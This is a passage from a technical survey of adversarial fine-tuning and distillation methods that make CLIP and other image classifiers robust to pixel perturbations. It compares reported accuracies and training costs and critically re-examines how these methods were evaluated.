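| Full fine-tuning | 3 units, 2.26 hours | 17 units, 13.50 hours | 5 units, 3.86 hours |
| Linear probing | 1 unit, 0.71 hours | 15 units, 11.98 hours | 3 units, 2.33 hours |

In every cell, a unit is between 0.71 and 0.80 hours. Training only the head cuts the time by more than two thirds without an attack, but by only 11% with the seven-step attack. Training only the biases took 12.98 hours and adapters took 13.27, only slightly less than full fine-tuning.

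Yuan and colleagues report a larger saving in training time for FullLoRA, from 11.17 hours to 8.39 on CIFAR-10. By the same count, with ten attack steps, freezing the weights should save only about one unit in 23. The reported saving is probably larger because their full fine-tuning also computed unneeded weight gradients during the attack steps. If so, skipping them would speed up full fine-tuning by nearly as much as FullLoRA does.

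Saving substantial time requires shortening the attack. One-step attacks cut the average training time to about a quarter, but the model can overfit to them, as Mądry and colleagues had seen. This is now called "catastrophic overfitting". When Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with one-step attacks at 8/255, its accuracy under PGD-10 ended near zero.

Fine-tuning was much more stable. They compared one-step with seven-step training on five datasets, using full fine-tuning, linear probing, bias-only tuning and adapters. For Swin-B, one-step training gave an average accuracy under PGD-10 that was only 0.39 points lower than seven-step training at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher. On the two datasets they also tested with AutoAttack, the average drop in accuracy was at most half a point.

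The problem returned at larger budgets, where training fewer weights did help. On Caltech256, full fine-tuning began to overfit at 12/255 and adapters at 16/255, while linear probing remained stable at 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that limiting how much the features can change keeps the network from reaching the degenerate solution.

However, all of their fine-tuning started from transformers that had been adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255. These models already had robust features, which fine-tuning mostly had to preserve and adapt. Fine-tuning has to change a standard model's features far more, so the fourfold saving may not carry over to the standard models for which FullLoRA and HyperAT were designed.

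## 2024 to 2026: keeping CLIP's general knowledge during adversarial fine-tuning

CLIP is useful because it can recognize things it wasn't fine-tuned to recognize, and adversarial fine-tuning damages that ability. TeCoA and FARE both lowered clean accuracy on datasets outside their training set. From 2024, several groups tried to reduce this loss. Some kept part of the model close to the original CLIP during adversarial fine-tuning, and others changed the text used to supervise the training.

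### Measuring what CLIP forgets

Forgetting means that accuracy on clean or attacked images drops on datasets that were not used for fine-tuning. Researchers usually compare average accuracy on 13 to 16 such datasets before and after fine-tuning. This works for clean images, but the original CLIP already misclassifies almost all attacked images. For those, it is more useful to compare fine-tuned models with each other to see how much of their robustness carries over to other datasets.

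Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, provide a typical example. They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with TeCoA at 1/255 and tested it on 14 other datasets, including these:

| Dataset | Clean, original CLIP | Clean, after TeCoA | AutoAttack at 1/255, after TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 96.41% | 91.48% | 74.86% |
| Caltech101 (varied objects) | 86.19% | 81.31% | 68.34% |
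| CIFAR-10 | 85.05% | 70.60% | 35.39% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.83% | 55.79% | 25.25% |
| Cars | 52.13% | 34.12% | 11.83% |
| Average of all 14 | 62.03% | 51.35% | 32.17% |

The original CLIP averaged 0.05% accuracy under the same attack. Clean accuracy fell by about five points on everyday objects and 28 points on dishes, so the average drop depends heavily on which datasets a paper includes.

Training on adversarial examples seems to reduce CLIP's average clean accuracy more than training on ImageNet does. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100,000 ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy fell only to 60.46%. With 100,000 captioned images from the web, it was 62.14%, slightly above the original model's. The comparison is rough because these runs used far fewer images than the TeCoA run.

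### PMG-AFT: tying the outputs to the original model

Wang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper had measured TeCoA's losses on TinyImageNet, proposed a remedy called PMG-AFT (pre-trained model guided adversarial fine-tuning). Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the training classes and $p_{\text{org}}(x)$ those of the original CLIP. The loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x',y)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_{\text{org}}(x')\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

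The second term keeps the model's outputs close to the original CLIP's. The third term makes the model's predictions on attacked and clean images agree, much as TRADES does.

The original CLIP receives the attacked image here, whereas FARE gives it the clean one. The model being fine-tuned starts as a copy of the original, so at first an attack that fools one also fools the other, and the second term rewards copying the mistake. The TeCoA term penalizes that mistake.

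Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet for ten epochs at 1/255. These are averages over TinyImageNet and 15 other datasets:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA alone | 46.99% | 26.96% |
| With the tie to the original CLIP | 58.28% | 28.44% |
| With both extra terms | 55.72% | 32.04% |

Tying the model to the original CLIP recovers most of the 13 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost, but adds little robustness. Most of the robustness gain comes from the third loss term, which doesn't involve the original CLIP. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 10.33% with TeCoA to 17.91% with PMG-AFT. PMG-AFT took 849 seconds per epoch to train, compared with 551 for TeCoA.

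Both extra terms compare only probabilities over the training classes, so embeddings can still drift in directions that don't affect those probabilities. Matching the embeddings directly should prevent this, but it gave worse results in these experiments. With squared distance, clean accuracy fell to 38.32%. The scale of the penalty may have been the problem. Xing and colleagues later added a similar penalty to TeCoA with all embeddings scaled to length 1, and clean accuracy rose by one percentage point.

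### TGA-ZSR: tying the attention maps

Yu, Zhang and Xu proposed TGA-ZSR (text-guided attention for zero-shot robustness) in 2024. It constrains an earlier stage of the computation. Its attention map scores each region of an image by how well it matches the text embedding of the correct class name. In a photograph of a dog, the region containing the dog should score highest. According to the survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a successful attack often shifts this map to the wrong part of the image.

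TGA-ZSR adds two penalties to the TeCoA loss. The first keeps the fine-tuned model's attention map for an attacked image close to the original CLIP's map for the clean image. The second keeps the fine-tuned model's map for the clean image close to that same map, to protect clean accuracy.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran the methods on TinyImageNet at 1/255, and TGA-ZSR clearly beat TeCoA. Averaged over 15 other datasets, TGA-ZSR had 54.58% clean accuracy against TeCoA's 43.08%, and 28.89% against 23.64% under AutoAttack at 1/255. Later tests on ImageNet, described below, make it hard to defend the claim in *Navigating the Trade-off* that moving from outputs to attention maps reflects a deeper understanding of the problem.

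### LORE: clean fidelity as a constraint

FARE's loss includes only attacked images, so it doesn't directly control the embeddings of clean ones. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) found that clean accuracy drops sharply early in FARE training when the perturbation budget is as large as 8/255 or 10/255. Adding a fixed penalty on the movement of clean embeddings helped preserve clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness.

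Their method, Lagrangian-Optimized Robust Embeddings, turns the penalty into a limit. It minimizes FARE's loss subject to

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2\;\le\;\rho\,\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

for almost every image x. If the original embedding has length 10 and ρ is 0.1, fine-tuning may move the clean embedding by at most $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$. Training enforces the limit approximately:

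1. PGD attacks the image as in FARE.
2. The encoder takes one or more gradient steps to reduce FARE's loss plus λ(x) times the amount by which the clean embedding exceeds its limit.
3. A small second network, which computes λ(x) from the original embedding, takes one step of its own. It raises λ for images over the limit and lowers it for images within.

The method therefore puts the most weight on preserving clean embeddings for images where the encoder has drifted too far, whereas a fixed penalty weights all images equally.

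The limit also implies that the cosine between the image and any text can change by at most $2\sqrt{\rho}$. For ρ = 0.1 that is 0.63, which is too loose to guarantee that any prediction stays the same, so the case for LORE rests on experiments. For comparison, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measured an average cosine of only 0.285 between an image and its own class text on 10,000 ImageNet images.

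Khodabandeh and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet for two epochs and tested it on 13 other datasets with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. The test budget in this table equals the training budget:

| Budget | Clean, FARE | Clean, LORE | Attacked, FARE | Attacked, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 35.6% | 38.7% |
| 2/255 | 54.1% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4/255 | 44.7% | 50.2% | 18.2% | 22.5% |

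The original CLIP averages 64.0% on clean images. LORE helps most at the largest budget, where FARE forgets most, but it barely helps on the satellite images of EuroSAT. At 4/255, clean accuracy there falls from 46.1% to 17.7% with LORE and to 15.7% with FARE. LORE may take several weight updates per batch of attacked images, so some of its gain could come from more training.

### QT-AFT: captions instead of class names

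The other approach gives the model better text. A class name such as "dog" leaves out details of a photograph such as the grass, the ball and the colour of the fur. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* measures how this omission affects the attacks used in training. TeCoA's attack lowered an image's average cosine similarity with its class text from 0.285 to 0.120, but lowered its similarity with a full caption only from 0.313 to 0.203. An attack aimed at both the original embedding and the caption lowered the similarity with the caption to 0.091.

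The resulting method, QT-AFT (quality text-guided adversarial fine-tuning), adds a caption term to FARE's loss. For image i in a batch of N, with caption $t_i$, the loss is

$$\big\|\phi(x_i')-\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2-10\,\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i'),\psi(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(\phi(x_i'),\psi(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

The second term is small when the attacked image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. A vision-language model wrote a caption of about 50 words for each ImageNet image.

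The experiments used ViT-B/16, two epochs on ImageNet and ten-step PGD at 4/255. AutoAttack at 4/255 ran on 1,000 images per dataset:

| Method | ImageNet, clean / attacked | Average of 16 other datasets, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 63.3% / 32.8% | 43.3% / 21.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.6% / 30.1% | 43.1% / 23.6% |
| FARE | 50.6% / 20.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| QT-AFT with class names | 58.0% / 26.9% | 49.7% / 23.3% |
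| QT-AFT with captions | 51.9% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 25.8% |

Captions give 2.5 points more robust accuracy than class names on the other datasets, but 7.3 points less on ImageNet. One would expect this if class names make the model specialize in the training classes.

It is less clear which part of the caption helps. Captions with all the nouns removed still gave 23.2% robust accuracy, about the same as class names. Captions with the words shuffled gave 24.0%, and nouns alone gave 25.6%. Part of the benefit may come simply from giving every image its own text.

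QT-AFT's robustness gain over FARE nearly disappeared on the larger ViT-L/14. Over 12 datasets, QT-AFT averaged 24.7% under AutoAttack and FARE 25.5%, although QT-AFT was 2.6 points better on clean images. FARE is ahead only because of PCAM; on the other 11 datasets, QT-AFT leads 24.3% to 23.5%, a much smaller lead than on ViT-B/16.

### Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning: attacks against richer descriptions

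Zhang and colleagues started from a related weakness. They attacked images of six kinds of animals by lowering the cosine similarity between each image and the standard text, "A photo of a" plus the class name. The attack always lowered that similarity, but when they scored the same images against richer descriptions of the class, the score fell for only 64.8% of them and rose for some. An encoder trained on such attacks may learn to resist only attacks on that one phrase.

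Their method, SAFT, has a language model describe what each class looks like and keeps the K = 5 descriptions closest to the class name in CLIP's text space. The filtering is meant to remove invented details. The attack then maximizes

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(\phi(x'),\psi(t_y^{(k)})\big)$$

so the perturbation has to move the image away from all five descriptions $t_y^{(k)}$ of its class y on average. The rest of the training loss comes from TGA-ZSR. One version, SAFT-L, uses descriptions written from the class name alone, and SAFT-M uses descriptions written with example images.

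ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with SAFT-L on TinyImageNet at 1/255 averaged 35.35% accuracy on the 15 other datasets under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255, 3.85 points more than with TGA-ZSR. Under AutoAttack the lead shrank to 1.17 points (30.06% against 28.89%). The standard deviation of SAFT-L's PGD average across training runs was 1.04 points, so the AutoAttack lead could easily be noise.

Average robust accuracy on four datasets varied irregularly with the number of descriptions. It was 50.26% with one description, 45.35% with four, 53.21% with five and 48.62% with six. There is no obvious reason why five should be so much better than four or six. Zhang and colleagues chose five based on these results, which may have inflated SAFT's lead because three of the four datasets were supposed to be unseen. SAFT also needs almost twice as much memory as TGA-ZSR.

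### Finetune Like You Pretrain: CLIP's own training recipe

Xing and colleagues changed both the text and the images. Their method, AdvFLYP, essentially continues CLIP's pretraining with attacked images. It uses one million image-text pairs from the web and CLIP's original contrastive loss. With $s_{ij}$ for the cosine between attacked image i and text j, the loss for a batch of N pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\Big(\log\sum_{j}e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}+\log\sum_{j}e^{(s_{ji}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Big)$$

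The first part of the loss measures how well each image matches its own text compared with the other texts in the batch, and the second measures how well each text matches its own image compared with the other images. Every image therefore affects the loss of the others, so the attack optimizes all 256 perturbations in a batch together. The text encoder stays frozen because training it as well lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

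The full version adds two pairs of penalties. The first pair is PMG-AFT's, applied to the texts in the batch instead of class names. The second pair keeps the fine-tuned model's embedding of the attacked image close to its embedding of the clean image and to the original CLIP's embedding of the attacked image.

Xing and colleagues retrained earlier methods on ImageNet for comparison. All models are ViT-B/32, trained with two-step PGD at 1/255, and the figures are averages over the same 14 datasets as before:

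| Method | Training data | Clean | PGD-10 at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | ImageNet | 59.45% | 21.92% | 20.97% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.35% | 33.77% | 32.17% |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.25% | 35.85% | 33.89% |
| TGA-ZSR | ImageNet | 53.28% | 37.93% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP, contrastive loss only | Web | 54.27% | 35.99% | 34.94% |
| AdvFLYP, full | Web | 55.84% | 39.15% | 37.74% |

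In AdvFLYP, the penalties on outputs mainly raised robust accuracy, and the penalties on embeddings mainly raised clean accuracy.

Two further experiments help separate the effect of the loss from those of the text and images. Using the contrastive loss with ImageNet's class names did no better than TeCoA (31.23% under AutoAttack, against 32.17%). Training on full captions for the same ImageNet images, with the penalties included, reached 36.93%. Using web data raised this by only 0.8 points. So most of AdvFLYP's advantage over PMG-AFT seems to come from detailed text and the additional penalties rather than web images. QT-AFT's comparison of captions with class names also suggests that detailed text helps.

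### How the fine-tuning dataset changes the ranking

Most early comparisons used TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues ran the same methods on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet, again with ViT-B/32 and a budget of 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-100 at 1/255, averaged over 15 other datasets:

| Method | Fine-tuned on TinyImageNet | Fine-tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 52.72% / 6.62% | 62.54% / 7.85% |
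| TeCoA | 43.08% / 26.00% | 53.58% / 31.29% |
| FARE | 58.68% / 17.88% | 58.29% / 30.86% |
| PMG-AFT | 37.42% / 27.54% | 54.99% / 32.78% |
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58% / 31.50% | 62.43% / 28.95% |
| SAFT-L | 55.27% / 35.35% | 63.14% / 30.82% |
| SAFT-M | 56.01% / 33.78% | 63.69% / 31.67% |

SAFT-L is the most robust method after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet but one of the least robust after fine-tuning on ImageNet. With the same change of dataset, TGA-ZSR drops from the best of the earlier methods to the worst, and PMG-AFT moves up to first place.

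Switching from TinyImageNet to ImageNet also helps TeCoA more than most of the specialized methods do. It raises clean accuracy by 10.5 points and robust accuracy by 5.3, with no change to the loss. A broad training set leaves less damage for these methods to repair, so their gains on TinyImageNet are weak evidence of what they add on ImageNet.

The comparison has two flaws. Training lasted ten epochs on TinyImageNet but one on ImageNet, so the length of training may explain some of the change. The comparison also counts each dataset as unseen when the model was trained on the other, although TinyImageNet consists of ImageNet pictures.

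### What later re-evaluations confirmed

Three later papers reran PMG-AFT alongside TeCoA. This table gives PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA in each paper's own tests, in percentage points. The test budget is the same as the training budget:

| Tests by | Fine-tuning set and budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +8.7 | +7.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | −5.7 | +3.1 |
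| Xing and colleagues | ImageNet, 1/255 | +2.9 | +1.7 |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | ImageNet, 4/255 | −0.2 | +1.8 |

PMG-AFT still improved robustness, but by much less than first reported. The gain in clean accuracy, the main evidence that PMG-AFT prevents forgetting, did not appear consistently.

The original PGD-10 test was also unusually weak. Undefended CLIP had 17.38% accuracy under it, compared with 3.06% under the same kind of attack in the tests by Xing and colleagues. PMG-AFT's accuracy was 14 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10 in its original paper, but two points lower in the rerun.

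TGA-ZSR is a more serious case. Xing and colleagues measured 37.93% accuracy under PGD-10 but 0.07% under AutoAttack, which is no better than an undefended model. They don't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues had found only a small drop, to 28.89%, after fine-tuning on TinyImageNet. The method may disturb gradients, or one of the AutoAttack runs may have gone wrong.

There is some independent evidence that TGA-ZSR loses much of its robustness under stronger attacks. When the PGD budget rose from 1/255 to 2/255, its average accuracy fell from 37.93% to 9.31%, while TeCoA's fell from 33.77% to 17.89%. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports 10.3% for TGA-ZSR under AutoAttack at 4/255, but that test is questionable because it also lists 0.2% clean accuracy on EuroSAT. Guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, so the class names were probably mismatched.

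This doubt extends to SAFT, which uses TGA-ZSR's loss. For its ImageNet models, Zhang and colleagues report only PGD results.

FARE's results depend on who trains it. Xing and colleagues and Khodabandeh and colleagues each used it to train ViT-B/32 on ImageNet at 1/255, and their tests share ten datasets. On those ten, FARE's average accuracy under attack at 1/255 is 22.1% in the first paper and 38.1% in the second. Full AdvFLYP averages 39.2% on the same datasets, and LORE averages 41.2%.

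These averages suggest that AdvFLYP's 17-point lead over FARE under AutoAttack comes mostly from a weak version of FARE. That version may be weak because it was trained with a two-step attack, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues had trained FARE with ten steps. The averages don't show which method is best, because Khodabandeh and colleagues used two of AutoAttack's four attacks and their original CLIP scores three points higher on clean images.

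All the methods trained at 1/255 also offer little protection against larger attacks. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, full AdvFLYP averaged 3.98% accuracy, TeCoA 2.49% and PMG-AFT 2.26%.

### Preserved knowledge or less training

A model can keep its clean accuracy simply by changing less during fine-tuning, but this makes it less robust. The FARE model of Xing and colleagues seems to be an example, since it has the highest clean accuracy of the fine-tuned models but low robustness. A method therefore has to outperform models that trade robustness for clean accuracy in simpler ways before we can conclude that it preserves knowledge more usefully.

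LORE is more robust than FARE would be expected to be at the same clean accuracy. The FARE model trained at 1/255 has 60.0% clean accuracy and 17.0% accuracy under attack at 2/255, while the one trained at 2/255 has 54.1% and 26.7%. A FARE model halfway between them would have about 57% clean accuracy and 22% under attack. LORE trained at 2/255 has the same clean accuracy and 29.6% under attack.

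Wang and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. PMG-AFT had higher clean and robust accuracy, but they measured robust accuracy with their weak PGD-10 attack.

Harder versions of ImageNet show how much forgetting remains. Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on ImageNet, and full AdvFLYP, fine-tuned on web data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255:

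| Test set | Original CLIP | PMG-AFT | AdvFLYP, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.75% / 1.14% | 61.74% / 39.42% | 52.43% / 31.15% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 65.10% / 6.32% | 59.94% / 40.95% | 60.40% / 42.45% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.47% / 5.08% | 36.91% / 25.07% | 37.07% / 25.36% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 33.28% / 0.12% | 21.47% / 9.61% | 22.36% / 10.72% |
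| ImageNet-A (photographs that standard models get wrong) | 29.71% / 0.09% | 12.32% / 3.01% | 13.32% / 4.04% |

PMG-AFT gains two points on clean ImageNet images but loses more than half of its accuracy on ImageNet-A, so testing only on the fine-tuning dataset would not reveal the damage. AdvFLYP loses almost as much as PMG-AFT on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and it also loses seven points on ImageNet. Its training on web captions did little to preserve CLIP's ability to recognize familiar objects in difficult photographs.

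## 2019 to 2026: distillation from teachers that are not robust

FARE and PMG-AFT both use the original CLIP, which is not robust, as a teacher while they train a copy of it to be robust. The first experiments on distilling robustness seemed to show that such a teacher would not work. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) trained a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then trained two students to reproduce its outputs on ordinary images. The students were another ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2, a much smaller network designed for phones. All three networks had clean accuracy above 93% but 0.0% accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255.

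An adversarially trained ResNet-18 was a far better teacher. It kept 44.46% accuracy under the same attack, and its students, trained only on clean images, kept 40.13% and 38.21%. Goldblum and colleagues' heading, "Non-robust teachers produce non-robust students", is true of distillation on clean images, but an experiment in their appendix shows that it isn't true in general.

### Why clean images are not enough

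Distillation on clean images specifies the student's outputs at those images but not at the points around them. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ is 0 in every clean image. Cats have $x_1 = 1$, dogs have $x_1 = -1$, and a positive score means "cat".

| | Score | Clean cat (1, 0) | Lowest score for the cat with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | $x_1$ | 1 | 0.9 |
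| Student | $x_1 + 10x_2$ | 1 | −0.1 |

The student matches the teacher exactly on every clean image, so its distillation loss is zero. But the attacker can lower $x_2$ to −0.1, a value absent from the student's training data, and make the student classify the cat as a dog.

This makes it surprising that the students of the robust ResNet-18 inherited any robustness. A robust network relies mostly on patterns that an attack can't easily change, and its probabilities reflect how strongly each image shows those patterns. A student trained to match these probabilities on many images probably learns to rely on similar patterns, though the loss doesn't require it.

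Robustness also did not always transfer from teacher to student. A MobileNetV2 distilled from a larger robust teacher, a WideResNet with 45.75% accuracy under attack, reached only 5.46%. The student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points above its teacher's, so it had evidently learned patterns that the teacher didn't use. The WideResNet may have fitted its training images so closely that its outputs on them were little more than the labels. Mixing in the true labels had a similar effect with the ResNet-18 teacher. When the labels made up just 5% of the loss, the student's robust accuracy fell from 38.21% to 9.65%.

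### Attacking the student but not the teacher

Goldblum and colleagues introduced Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD). It uses PGD to attack the student and trains the student to give the attacked image x′ the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean image x.

The student now has to give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image. In the example above, the attack would find $x_2 = -0.1$, and training would shrink the coefficient of 10.

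The teacher does the same job here as the label in ordinary adversarial training, and a label has no robustness either. Goldblum and colleagues designed ARD for robust teachers but also tried two standard ones. These are the results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10:

| Teacher | Student's training | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | Clean images | 93.53% | 0.0% |
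| Robust ResNet-18 | Clean images | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| None | Ordinary adversarial training | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| None | TRADES | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| Standard ResNet-18 | ARD | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| Standard WideResNet | ARD | 84.43% | 42.51% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | ARD | 79.47% | 50.22% |

Attacking the student during distillation raised its robust accuracy from zero to 44.61% with the same standard ResNet-18 teacher. TRADES, which also trains a network to give matching outputs on clean and attacked images but takes its targets from the network itself, achieved almost the same result. The standard teacher therefore gave the student a different balance between clean and robust accuracy but, unlike the robust teacher, made it no more robust than it could have been without a teacher.

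ARD takes about as long as adversarial training because running the attack takes most of the computation in both. With a robust WideResNet as teacher, ARD took 41.06 hours, compared with 41.09 for adversarial training and 5.13 for distillation on clean images.

### Mixing a standard teacher's outputs with the labels

Three years later, Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, tested what a standard teacher can add when it is no larger than the student. Both networks were ResNet-18s. Their method, Adversarial Knowledge Distillation (AKD), trains the student on a blend of the true label y and the teacher's probabilities g:

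$$L_{\text{AKD}}=L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x'),\;\alpha\,g(x')+(1-\alpha)\,y\big)$$

Unlike in ARD, the teacher here receives the attacked image, and an attack on the student may also fool a standard teacher. Suppose an attacked image of a cat makes the teacher output 90% "dog" and 10% "cat". With α = 0.5, the blended target is 55% "cat", which is still correct. With α = 0.6, it is 46% "cat" and 54% "dog", so the student learns the mistake. If α is at most 0.5, no wrong class can receive more weight in the target than the correct one.

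The results fit this arithmetic. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Teacher | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 84.22% / 46.99% | 56.91% / 19.67% |
| One standard network, α = 0.5 | 86.28% / 44.63% | 61.90% / 21.23% |
| One standard network, α = 0.6 | 86.22% / 39.80% | 62.09% / 19.56% |
| Four standard networks, α = 0.5 | 86.91% / 45.64% | 63.11% / 21.98% |
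| One robust network, α = 0.75 | 82.70% / 47.66% | 56.87% / 24.61% |

On CIFAR-100, a standard teacher raised clean accuracy by five points and left robust accuracy the same or slightly higher. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by two points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.4, so the summary that standard teachers improve clean accuracy "while preserving robustness" is slightly overstated. Maroto and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 benefits more because many of its classes are similar, and the teacher's probabilities contain information about those similarities that a single label lacks.

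Giving the teacher the clean image removes most of the risk. Maroto and colleagues also tried RSLAD, an earlier method that does this and trains the student on clean images too. With a standard teacher and no label mixing, the CIFAR-10 student reached 85.47% clean and 46.11% robust accuracy. Compared with training without a teacher, clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher and robust accuracy was 0.9 points lower.

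All these students were trained from scratch on CIFAR. With CLIP, teacher and student can instead start from the same pretrained weights, and the main concern is to preserve as much as possible of what those weights encode.

### Adversarial Prompt Distillation

*Adversarial Prompt Distillation for Vision-Language Models* applies the idea to prompt tuning. Its method, APD, uses one copy of a standard CLIP model as the teacher and another as the student. The original weights stay frozen, and each copy has its own learned prompts, with 16 vectors in each of the 12 layers of both the image and text encoders. Let T(x) and S(x′) be the class probabilities of the teacher and student.

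1. PGD attacks the student, looking for the x′ that most increases its error on the true label.
2. The teacher classifies the clean image x, and the student classifies x′.
3. The student's prompts change to reduce $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'),T(x))$, the divergence between the two outputs.
4. The teacher's prompts change to reduce $L_{\text{CE}}(T(x),y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x),S(x'))$, with β = 0.2.

The first term improves the teacher's accuracy on the new task, and the second moves the teacher's answers towards those the student can currently give under attack. The student gets its training targets only from the teacher. After training, only the student is needed.

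The experiments used 16 training images per class on each of 11 datasets, and a two-step attack at 1/255 during training. For CLIP ViT-B/16, these are average accuracies under PGD-100 at 1/255:

| Where the prompts go | Adversarial prompt tuning, no teacher | APD |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder only | 3.86% | 4.11% |
| Image encoder only | 39.72% | 42.33% |
| Both encoders | 43.78% | 48.38% |

Distillation can't make text-only prompts robust because these prompts, like AdvPT's, leave the image encoder unprotected. When both encoders have prompts, distillation raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points and clean accuracy from 70.98% to 75.73%. FAP, an earlier method that also tunes prompts in both encoders, reached 75.34% clean accuracy and 45.25% robust accuracy.

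A large part of APD's advantage comes from one dataset, the satellite images of EuroSAT. Tuning both sets of prompts without a teacher gave only 36.0% clean accuracy there, while APD gave 76.9%. Over the other ten datasets, the teacher's contribution shrinks to 1.1 points of clean accuracy and 3.4 points of robust accuracy, and APD's lead over FAP in robust accuracy shrinks from 3.1 points to 2.1. APD was still ahead of FAP on ten of the 11 datasets, and its average lead under AutoAttack at 1/255 was 3.42 points.

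With the larger ViT-L/14, the reported robust accuracy rises to 73.53%, but this figure is doubtful. Even text-only prompts reached 38.03% on the same model, so the attack probably failed on many images. The attack's step size was 1/255, as large as the whole budget, and the AutoAttack test covered only ViT-B/16.

The paper also tested a version that first tunes the teacher on clean images and then freezes it. This beat the methods without a teacher in both clean and robust accuracy, but joint tuning did better still. The feedback has to stay weak, because robust accuracy peaked at β = 0.2, and above 0.4 the teacher's accuracy dropped so much that the student's clean and robust accuracy fell too.

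### Heterogeneous Proxy Transfer

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (January 2026), Fu, Huang and Zhang again gave attacked images to a standard teacher, but chose one with a different architecture. Some versions of CLIP use a transformer as the image encoder, and others use a ResNet. Fu and colleagues attacked each version and found that the others still classified most of the resulting images correctly. Even when they attacked ViT-B/32 at 8/255, the other versions kept at least three quarters of their clean accuracy. They call this "proxy adversarial robustness".

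Their method, Heterogeneous Proxy Transfer (HPT), uses it to label attacked images. The proxy P is a frozen, standard ViT-B/16, and the target T is the ViT-B/32 that they want to harden. PGD attacks the target, and both models then classify the same attacked image. The target learns to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x')\,\|\,P(x')\big)$$

PMG-AFT has a term of the same form, but early in its training, attacks on the student also fool the teacher. A proxy with a different architecture usually still classifies the attacked image correctly.

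Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on TinyImageNet for ten epochs at 1/255 and tested on 16 datasets. Adding the HPT loss to their PMG-AFT baseline raised average accuracy under PGD-10 from 29.95% to 38.06%, but clean accuracy fell from 55.18% to 52.31%. The original CLIP has 59.88%. Their repair, Generalization-Pivot Decoupling (GPD), splits training into two stages:

1. A warm-up with a very low learning rate, in which the proxy receives the clean image instead of the attacked one. A running average of the target's weights, starting from the original CLIP, gives the "warm-up model".
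2. HPT with a learning rate a thousand times higher. At the start of each later epoch, the method replaces the target's weights with the average of their current values and those of the warm-up model.

The second stage can thus make large changes to resist attacks, while the averaging keeps pulling the weights back towards the original CLIP. Here are the averages over all 16 datasets, with every attack at 1/255:

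| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack, first two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.88% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.18% | 29.95% | 5.58% |
| HPT alone | 52.31% | 38.06% | not reported |
| HPT-GPD | 57.75% | 35.16% | 11.43% |

HPT-GPD has clean accuracy only two points below the original CLIP's and the highest robust accuracy of the methods tested with AutoAttack. It also trains faster than PMG-AFT, taking 1,486 seconds per epoch compared with 1,817.

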